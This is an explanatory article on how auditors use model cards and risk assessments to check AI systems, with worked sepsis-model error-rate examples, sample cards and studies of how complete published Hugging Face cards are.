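# Model cards and standardised risk assessments in AI audits

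## What model cards, risk assessments and audits are

A model card is a structured document that accompanies a trained AI model and records its intended use, test results and limits. The model's developer usually writes it. A standardised risk assessment is a fixed set of steps, questions and rating rules for identifying and rating the harms a system could cause. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Model cards and risk assessments contain written claims about a system, and auditors can start by checking whether those claims are true.

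Auditing is an old profession with its own international standards, but the model card dates only from 2018, when machine-learning researchers adapted it from the labels and datasheets of other industries.

### Models and systems

A developer makes a model by running a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the examples in a dataset. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model, for the neural networks behind most current AI, as the trained parameters plus the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. Under recital 97 (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*), a model is an essential component of a system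 but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission notes that an AI agent will usually be a system by this test, because it usually has some form of interface.

For an audit, it makes sense to count the safeguards and the users as parts of the system. A model that predicts illness, for example, only produces a score. Whether the score helps a patient depends on the threshold at which the software raises an alert, the screen where the alert appears and the nurse who reads it. There is precedent for including people in the 2019 framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under which humans can serve as a system's sensors and actuators. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the bank employee who approves or refuses a loan is therefore part of the credit-scoring system.

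The terms "AI model" and "AI system" still have no settled definitions. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and they found five partly conflicting senses of "AI model" in a single 2024 OECD memorandum. A Chinese court has already had to rule on the boundary between the two. In a case over the chat application AlienChat, it held the application's developers responsible for obscene output, rather than the underlying model, because the components around the model had elicited the behaviour. The distinction also matters to auditors, because good test results for a model are weak evidence about the system that contains it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component examined in isolation.

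### Evaluation, risk assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. They use "verification" only for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and say an audit involves both. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines an audit more narrowly, as a formalised evaluation process with a particular underlying test procedure. A risk assessment concerns possible future events. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines risk as the effect of uncertainty and adds that people often express it as a combination of an event's consequences and likelihood.

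Suppose a hospital buys a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before the sale, the vendor's engineers evaluate the model by running it on old patient records and counting the cases it caught, the cases it missed and the false alarms. The vendor reports the results of this evaluation in the model card, along with a description of what the model is for.

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) published a one-page "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model, patterned on product information for food, drugs and medical devices. The label warns clinicians not to use the model in settings where it hasn't been evaluated, rely on it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, use it in intensive care without further evaluation, or automate treatment with it. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis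 Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the developers designed the model for adults who arrive at the emergency department and never trained it to detect sepsis in intensive care, which helps explain the intensive care warning.

The risk assessment for the same purchase covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious the harm would be. This is separate from measuring accuracy, as an example from Sendak and colleagues shows. A team had built a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. Its agreed purpose was to prompt early conversations about palliative care. During a planning discussion, someone asked whether the model could also decide who goes to intensive care. The team recalled a 2015 model that predicted death among pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as *less* likely to die. That prediction matched the records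 because the hospital had sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they received more treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on the old records would not have revealed this risk.

An auditor then compares the vendor's accuracy figures and warnings from the card, and the dangers and safeguards listed in the risk assessment, with what happens on the wards.

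### Criterion, evidence, finding

ISO describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates how far it satisfies the audit criteria. The criteria are the rules, standards or published claims against which the auditor compares the evidence. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The finding is the result of the comparison.

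Suppose the card for the sepsis model warns against use in intensive care without further evaluation, and the auditor adopts that warning as a criterion. The auditor checks the alert log for a sample of weeks and finds alerts for intensive-care beds. The auditor then asks the hospital for a record of any further evaluation, and it has none. The log and the hospital's answer are the evidence. The finding is a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to fulfil a requirement. If the criterion is a law, auditors call the failure non-compliance. The auditor weighs all the findings together to reach an overall conclusion. Auditors normally use samples because their time and budget are limited, and the choice of sample affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

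ISO wrote these guidelines for auditing management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the specific competence the subject needs, which is a substantial requirement for AI.

The choice of criteria affects how hard an audit is to pass. ISO's list of possible criteria includes laws, published standards, and the policies and requirements that an organisation sets for itself. A vendor's own model card can therefore serve as the criterion, but an audit is easy to pass if the card commits the vendor to very little. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of merely validating an approach the company chose in advance.

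### First-, second- and third-party audits

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Some writers on AI use the labels differently from ISO. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the EU, classifies audits by whether the auditor has a contract with the developer.

| Kind of audit | Auditor, in ISO's usage | In the sepsis example | Auditor, in *Addressing the regulatory gap* |
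|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation itself, or someone acting on its behalf | The vendor's quality team checks the card against the company's test records | The organisation that developed the system |
| Second-party | A party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, or someone acting for that party | The hospital, or a consultant it hires, inspects the vendor | A contractor of the developer, such as a consulting firm |
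| Third-party | An independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a public authority | A certification body or a health regulator inspects the vendor | An independent organisation with no contract with the developer |

A certification body that works under contract for the vendor is a third-party auditor in ISO's usage but a second-party auditor in the other. ISO's usage is more established and defines a third-party auditor as independent of both the developer and the customer. The label alone gives little information about funding, so a reader of any audit report still needs to know who chose the auditor and who paid.

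### Where the documents came from

The oldest template for AI documentation is the datasheet for electronic components. Every component an electronics manufacturer sells comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for datasets used to train models. They argued that a dataset is like a component because engineers build it into products that may behave very differently from the part itself, and a small flaw in it can affect the whole product. Their example was commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which was almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

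An average over all faces would have hidden that gap. The researchers drew on medicine, where clinical trials with too narrow a range of participants had produced drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for people of some ages, sexes and races. Gebru and colleagues point to a plan that the US Food and Drug Administration promoted in 2014 to make trial results available by subgroup. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) date a similar federal mandate to 1998. They also cite car safety, where testers introduced dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women suffered more serious head injuries in side impacts. Disaggregated evaluation is the equivalent for AI, with test results broken down by group or condition instead of given as one average.

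Food labels were a third precedent. In 1990 the US Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which made a standard "Nutrition Facts" panel compulsory on certain foods. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) modelled a summary of a dataset's "ingredients" on this panel and reviewed the research on whether such labels work. Most of it was favourable. In one survey more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food, and five years after the law about a third had stopped buying some product because of what they read there. Consumers also reported confusion about the "Daily Value" figures. This is decent evidence that shoppers use a short standard label, but much weaker evidence about auditors, who have different questions and far more time. Holland and colleagues also note that the research concentrates on consumers and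 has less on how labels changed the food industry.

Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to trained models instead of data. They posted their proposal in 2018 and presented it in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Atlanta. A model card would be one or two pages long, focus on disaggregated results, and state what the model is for. It would also list out-of-scope uses, meaning those the developer says the model is not suited to. The researchers based this section partly on the warning labels on food and toys.

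The model card lacked the institutional backing of the older documents. International standards specify how manufacturers must test an electronic component, federal law requires the nutrition panel, and regulators review the design of a drug trial before it starts. Mitchell and colleagues observed that machine learning in 2018 had no standard stress tests or reporting format. Each developer therefore decided what to test and how to describe the results.

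### What standard documents should do for auditors

The main argument for using these documents in audits is that they save auditors work. Before checking an undocumented system, an auditor has to find out from code, contracts and interviews what the system is for, which version is running, what data went into it and which tests anyone has run. A complete model card and a risk assessment in a known format should provide this information, and if every vendor uses the same format, the auditor can also compare products.

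Governments have adopted a version of this reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosures and access to the system support evaluations and audits, which in turn support consequences such as legal liability and regulation. The report calls documentation "a critical input to transparency and evaluation". The accountancy firm PwC told the agency that auditors need, among other things, a description of how the developer built the model, the training data, and the results of tests during development.

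The audited party writes these documents itself, which is an obvious weakness. Holland and colleagues noted in 2018 that under the datasheet proposal a dataset's creators would fill in the sheet, not its users or any outside party. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant as verification or proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creator, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended third-party audits as one complement. Auditors therefore rely on cards to save them work, while readers rely on auditors to check the cards before trusting them.

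A vendor's written claims are useful to an auditor even though the vendor has a stake in the result. A specific accuracy figure can be tested, and a false figure is easier to expose than a vague assurance. Omissions are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about the most capable AI systems rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential, so publishing more would not fully solve the problem, and they conclude that auditors need secure access to non-public information.

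Hiring an outsider does not remove the conflict of interest either. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of third-party auditing, warns that conflicts of interest can also compromise outside auditors, as in audits of companies' environmental and social records. Readers of AI evaluations can seldom judge how serious the problem is. Staufer and colleagues studied 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published by developers and outside bodies between 2023 and 2025. They gave each report 0 to 2 points for how thoroughly it disclosed various facts about the evaluation. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. These scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the testing, which may have been good in many cases, but readers cannot tell from the report alone.

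## What a model card records, field by field

Mitchell and colleagues divided their model card into nine fields: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Each field has prompts, such as "Decision thresholds" or "Out-of-scope use cases", and the developer writes the answers. The researchers expected developers to tailor the list to the model and did not mean it to be exhaustive. This flexibility makes the format usable for almost any model, but it also lets a developer fill in all nine fields without giving an auditor anything to test.

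### Model details and intended use

The model details section lists the developer's name, the model's date, version and type, the training methods, the licence, and an address for questions. Readers can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest. The version number matters most to an auditor, who compares it with the version running in the hospital or bank. If the two differ, the test results on the card are for another model. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, so a short entry can be adequate. An entry such as "deep learning model, updated regularly" is inadequate because nobody can match it to a particular model.

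The intended-use field lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind, followed by the out-of-scope uses. Developers may define the tasks as broadly as they like. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of a model that recognises plants, either worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. The worldwide claim is more attractive to buyers, but an auditor could fairly ask the developer to support it with test results from every continent.

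For out-of-scope uses, developers should consider what technology people might confuse with the model and what related tasks they might try it on. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. An auditor can search the system's input logs for shorter texts. An entry such as "not for unethical purposes" doesn't identify the tasks it excludes, so an auditor would have to decide what it meant before testing it.

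### Factors

A factor is anything that could make the model perform better or worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe three kinds: groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, and the environment. A face detector's accuracy may depend on a person's age or skin type, the camera's lens and software, and the lighting. Humid air can also reduce accuracy.

The developer lists two sets of factors. The "relevant factors" are those that could foreseeably affect performance, and the developer also explains how it identified them. The "evaluation factors" are those for which the card reports results. If the two lists differ, the developer should explain why. For example, skin type is relevant to face detection, but the developer may have no test photographs labelled by skin type. An auditor can compare the lists to find weaknesses that the developer foresaw but did not test, and then ask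 for those tests or run them.

The auditor also needs to know who assigned people to groups. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. If neither exists, they suggest datasets of public figures whose identities are publicly known. Privacy limits what a developer can do, and they advise consulting legal and privacy experts before inferring anyone's group from a photograph.

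A common but uninformative entry in this field would be "performance may vary across demographic groups". It names no group and is true of nearly every model that processes data about people.

### Metrics and decision thresholds

In the metrics field, the developer lists its performance measures and explains why it chose them. Many models are classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A classifier with two categories can make two kinds of mistake.

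Suppose a developer tests a sepsis model on the records of 10,000 past patients, of whom 1,000 had sepsis. The model raises an alert for 940 of the patients with sepsis (true positives, or TP) and misses 60 (false negatives, FN). Among the 9,000 patients without sepsis, it raises an alert for 180 (false positives, FP) and raises no alert for 8,820 (true negatives, TN). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix, and it yields four error rates.

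| Error rate | Formula | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 180 / 9,000 = 2% | Share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | Share of patients with sepsis whom the model missed |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 180 / 1,120 = 16% | Share of alerts that were false |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 60 / 8,880 = 0.7% | Share of patients without an alert who had sepsis |

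Some developers report precision and recall instead. Precision (84% here) is 1 minus the false discovery rate, and recall (94% here) is 1 minus the false negative rate.

Different people care about different errors. In the paper's example of a surveillance system, the operators want a low false negative rate so that they miss nobody, while the people under surveillance want a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report all four rates and explain which they prioritised. A single accuracy figure is much less useful. The sepsis model is right for 97.6% of patients, but a model that never raised an alert would be right for 90% while missing every case.

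The false discovery and false omission rates also depend on how common the condition is. Suppose another hospital uses the same model on 10,000 patients, only 100 of whom have sepsis. If the model still misses 6% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other patients, it will produce 94 true alerts and 198 false ones, and the false discovery rate will rise from 16% to 68%. An auditor who sees good precision on a card should ask how common the condition was in the test data.

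Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the decision threshold is the score at which the software acts. Lowering the threshold for the sepsis alert would catch more cases and produce more false alarms. An error rate means little without its threshold. A developer could set the threshold at zero, which would raise an alert for every patient, and truthfully report that its model misses nobody. The prompts cover the threshold and the reason for choosing it, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a digital card include a slider so that readers can see the results at other settings. The auditor checks whether the running system uses the threshold on the card, because the published error rates no longer apply if a hospital has changed it.

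For models that output a price or a risk score, developers can compare the average and spread of the outputs across groups. For speech recognition models, they can compare the share of words the model gets wrong across groups of speakers.

### Evaluation data and training data

The evaluation-data field lists the datasets used to test the model, the reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing. Mitchell and colleagues want at least some of these datasets to be public so that third parties can use them. With a public dataset and access to the model, an auditor can rerun the test and compare the results. An auditor cannot do this from a card that says only "Tested on a held-out internal dataset", even if that description is accurate.

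Preprocessing matters because it can remove the hard cases. One of the paper's examples is dropping images that contain no face. That may be reasonable for a smile detector that only receives faces, but it would hide a fault in a product that sometimes mistakes a lamp for a face. Similarly, if the developer of a sepsis model dropped patients with incomplete records, the data would leave out many of the people a busy emergency department treats.

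A model should be tested on difficult cases as well as on data that resembles typical use. For example, if a model is meant for a workplace where the staff are much alike, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests one test on people who match the staff and another on people who may be harder for the model, such as children, the elderly and others from outside the usual workforce. Where no suitable data exists, the paper accepts synthetic data, meaning artificial examples made for the purpose.

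Ideally the developer would describe the training data in the same detail as the evaluation data. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that the training data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, and in that case they ask for basic facts about how it is distributed across groups, which a phrase such as "a large and diverse dataset" does not provide. These facts help an auditor investigate a poor result, because the cause may be that a group had few training examples. An auditor with access to both datasets can also check for overlap between them, since a good result on an example from the training data is poor evidence of how the model will perform on new cases.

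### Quantitative analyses

The quantitative analyses contain the results, which Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to break down by the factors listed earlier. The sepsis example shows the reason for this disaggregated evaluation. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis belong to group A and 100 to group B.

| Group | Patients with sepsis | Missed | False negative rate | 95% confidence interval |
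|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 36 | 4% | about 3% to 5.5% |
| B | 100 | 24 | 24% | about 17% to 33% |
| Both | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | about 5% to 8% |

The average of 6% does not show that the model is six times as likely to miss a patient in group B as in group A. It is close to group A's rate because group A makes up nine-tenths of the cases.

The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each figure, which shows how far chance could have affected it. If researchers drew many samples of patients and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Group B's interval is wide because it rests on only 100 cases, but it lies well above group A's, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If group B had only 10 patients and the model missed 2 of them, the interval would run from about 6% to 51%, and an auditor could conclude very little.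 Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals where possible. If the developer also publishes the counts, an auditor can recalculate the intervals in minutes.

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation from sampling. It does not account for wrong labels or for test patients who differ from those on the ward, so a result can be misleading even when its interval is narrow.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish unitary results, which cover one factor at a time, from intersectional results, which combine two or more. They explain the need for intersectional results with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white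 women and the factory workers were Black men, so Black women had no chance of either job.

Model results can hide the same pattern. Imagine a test on 400 patients with sepsis, 100 in each combination of age and sex:

| Patients missed | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 65 and over | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All ages | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

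A developer who reported age and sex separately would find a miss rate of 10% for each age group and each sex, even though the model misses younger women and older men three times as often as the other patients.

However, intersectional testing requires much more data. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types make 60 combinations, so 1,000 cases would leave an average of about 17 in each. Developers have to choose which combinations to report, and an auditor can ask how they chose. A developer could hide a weak result by merging a small group into a larger one or omitting the combination where the model fails.

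Some formal definitions of fairness also require equal results across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equality of odds requires equal false negative and false positive rates. The model in the first example meets neither definition.

### Ethical considerations and caveats

Under ethical considerations, the developer records whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about health or safety, for example, and what was done to reduce the risks. The developer also describes who could be harmed, how likely and serious the harm is, and which uses are especially fraught. If the developer cannot determine the risks, Mitchell and colleagues want the developer to record that they were considered but remain unknown.

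A developer can make the same entry in a model card whether or not it did the work, so auditors can ask for records to tell the difference. If the card mentions a review by an external board, the board should have minutes. If it mentions a safeguard, an engineer should be able to demonstrate it. A statement that the company "takes fairness seriously" gives the auditor no event or feature to look for. Even a full entry is looser than a standardised risk assessment, because the card has no fixed rules for rating harms.

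The final field, caveats and recommendations, covers anything the other fields leave out, such as groups missing from the test data, further tests that the results suggest, and the characteristics of an ideal test dataset. An auditor can treat these as a list of unfinished work and check whether the developer did any of it before the next version. Advice that "users should conduct their own testing" may be sound, but it is too general to help users decide what to test.

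### The two sample cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format works. One describes a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to photographs, finding smiling pictures in a collection and describing images to blind people. The card rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. This is a good out-of-scope entry because an auditor can check it against how a customer uses or advertises the product.

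The researchers trained and tested the detector on separate parts of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. They listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors but reported results only for gender and age, the only two they had labels for. Annotators had judged both from appearance, choosing between two values for each. The researchers listed the missing race and skin-type results and the binary treatment of gender as caveats.

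At a threshold of 0.5, all four overall error rates were between 4% and 14%. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many new samples from the test results to see how much the rates vary. The breakdown showed that men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so more of the "smiles" it found on their faces were not smiles. The researchers suggested further training with photographs of older men.

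An auditor should be careful with that second result, because older men would have a higher false discovery rate if they smiled less often in the photographs, even if the detector treated every face alike. Comparing false positive rates, which the card also reports, would help to show whether the difference comes from the detector or from how often each group smiles. The two measures are easy to confuse, and even the card's verbal definition of the false discovery rate reads more like the false positive rate, which is a good reason to print the formulas.

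The evaluation data is also a poor match for the intended use. The detector is particularly intended for younger audiences, but the test photographs show celebrities whom annotators sorted only into "young" and "old". The paper describes the choice of dataset as a basic proof of concept. The dataset works well for demonstrating the format, but results on it would be weak evidence for a commercial product.

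The other card covers the TOXICITY classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. Jigsaw intended it to support human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments. Fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals are out of scope.

The model was tested on artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms, such as words for sexual orientation, into templates. Every term appeared in both toxic and harmless statements. Real comments would have been a poor test because the abuse in them is often aimed disproportionately at particular groups. A model trained on such comments can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse.

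The card compares versions 1 and 5 of the model. Version 1 performed poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched complaints from early users. The Perspective team then worked to reduce the bias, and version 5 performed more evenly. An auditor who relied on the card for one version while a website ran the other would misjudge how the website's model handles comments that mention gay people. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with every release, and that routine cards might have helped the team find some of the problems sooner.

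This card reports pinned AUC, a measure that does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The pinned version calculates this for each identity term against a common background of other comments. This is sensible for comparing groups, but a website that hides every comment scoring above 0.8 cannot use it to work out how many harmless comments it will hide.

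Other parts of the toxicity card are less informative. The training data is proprietary, although the card describes it as comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* with crowdsourced labels. The ethics entry lists five values, including community, transparency and inclusivity, but its only testable statement is that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. An auditor could confirm that the history is ignored by examining the inputs. Nobody could check the rest of the entry, even though the card comes from the paper that introduced the format.

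### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

Developers still publish cards of this kind for narrow models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one for a classifier that detects possible images of child sexual abuse. Platforms can find known images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material. A newly made image has no fingerprint on file, so platforms need a classifier to estimate whether it shows abuse.

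In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026), François, Mitchell and colleagues complained that developers of classifiers that detect child abuse images published almost no standard documentation. Buyers often could not tell whether a vendor had trained its model on confirmed abuse images or had combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined approach can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. They wanted developers to report error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region, and separately for photographs and AI-generated images.

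OpenAI's card meets much of that request. It is the first for any classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST builds free software for online safety teams and connected the classifier to its product at launch, so it has an interest in the classifier's success. The card covers photographic and AI-generated material. OpenAI discloses that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that it has not been tested on video. Most of the original nine fields appear under other names, but ethics has no separate heading.

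The most serious result is in the breakdown by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the card, reports that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of those for the other groups, which makes its false negative rate roughly two and a half to four times as high for the images tagged as Black. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model-card paper, co-wrote the commentary.

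Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if the test had included only 100 images tagged as Black, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 52% to 70%, assuming the images were independent. Images from the same case may look alike, which would widen the interval.

Outsiders can also use the published figures to judge how much work the classifier creates for human reviewers. In Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. The company adds that each flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of images among 52% as many flags means 1.9 times the precision. A platform still needs the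 card's more detailed figures on precision and recall to learn the precision itself, which could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 87%.

Three early users reported results that sound comparable but measure different things:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is close to a measure of precision.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, and only for that type of image.
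- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.

None of them predicts the results another platform will get. As ROOST notes, the card explains that precision can differ greatly between a prepared test set and real traffic. Abuse images are probably far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set built to contain them, and, as in the sepsis example, a larger share of flags are false when what is being detected is rarer.

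A platform that knows about these weaknesses can work around them, for instance by sending more images to human reviewers or adding a second detection tool. It cannot tell whether a competing classifier would be better, because the other developers have not published cards. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the racial gap, but they expect it to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. The cause could be a shortage of training images, poor image quality or mistaken tags, and each would need a different remedy. The researchers also want other providers to investigate their own classifiers, and the field to agree on standard metrics. They criticise the use of US racial categories, which do not measure physical characteristics such as skin tone. OpenAI's evaluation factor therefore does not quite match what the original card calls the relevant factor.

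Offenders might use such results to evade detection, which is an argument for keeping them secret. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that cybersecurity experts broadly agree that relying on secrecy does more harm than good. The comparison with cybersecurity is plausible, though they give no evidence from child safety that publication is harmless. They also think developers hesitate because nobody wants to be the first to publish imperfect results.

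All these figures come from OpenAI or its partners. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card is only as reliable as its author, who may make honest mistakes as well as deceive. They called for third-party audits, feedback from a wider range of users, and adversarial testing, in which people with and without technical training try to make the model fail. However, an outside auditor would struggle to repeat OpenAI's tests because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues propose that trusted bodies keep a verified test set on a closed server. One such body is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier. Developers would submit their models and receive results by group and type of image, in a standard format for the card, without seeing the images. OpenAI also calls for shared,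 independent benchmarking in its card, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of existing detection tools.

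## How complete published model cards are

An entry in a model card can be missing, uninformative or false, and each fault needs a different remedy. Suppose a developer has never tested its sepsis model on children. If the developer leaves this out of the card, the entry is missing, and a compulsory field in the template might have prompted the developer to write it. If the developer writes only that clinicians should "use the model with appropriate care", the entry is uninformative. A compulsory field would not fix this, because the developer has already filled it in. Somebody has to read the entry and ask for a better one. If the developer reports good results for children, the entry is false, and an auditor can discover this only by checking the test records or testing the model.

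Most research on published cards has counted missing entries, which are the easiest to find.

### Missing entries

The largest count is from October 2022 and is now out of date. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories then on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 32,111, or 42.8%, had a card. (The paper prints 44.2%, which does not match its counts.) But the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

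Liang and colleagues identified the sections in each card by searching its headings and text for keywords, such as mentions of carbon dioxide for the section on environmental impact. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. These gaps matter to auditors because the missing sections would contain the claims they most need to test. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

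Only 639 cards covered environmental impact, and in 542 of them the text matched a template that model-building software inserts automatically. Software can estimate a model's carbon emissions without the developer's help, but the developer has to supply the list of uses they considered and ruled out.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents from about the same time and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each. The sample had 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that did not claim to be model cards. Only 32% of the documents named a use the model was unsuitable for, and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all.

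Hugging Face displays a model's README file under the label "Model Card" and does not check what the developer writes in it. Bhat and colleagues found that these files were, on average, about as informative as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards, so the label alone seems to have done little to improve them. Documents from companies and from GitHub developers who chose the format themselves covered more of the recommended topics.

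More recent evidence shows no improvement. Hugging Face had over 930,000 models by September 2024. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, March 2025) reported on the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators read every card and rated each of 39 entries as complete, partial or absent, with the final rating decided by majority.

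| Entry | Share of the 500 models with no information |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Recommendations | 96% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 59% |

These figures are not evidence of a decline since 2022, because the two studies differ in scope and method. Liang and colleagues covered every kind of model and used a keyword search, which can count a passing mention, while Kadasi and colleagues covered one task and used human readers. The newer sample also includes many models that hardly anyone uses. Kadasi and colleagues picked its 500 models from a pool of 1,207, in which the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. The percentages are therefore better evidence about what developers upload than about what users rely on. Even so, 99% is a very high share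 of cards to list no out-of-scope uses.

### Filling the gaps

Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody supplies a missing card. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. That is quick, but it leaves no time for new tests, so cards like these can only collect what is already known about a model.

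The researchers uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Their method, called difference-in-differences, calculates the effect as

effect = (change in downloads for models with new cards) − (change in downloads for the control group)

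so that a general rise or fall in downloads does not count as an effect of the cards.

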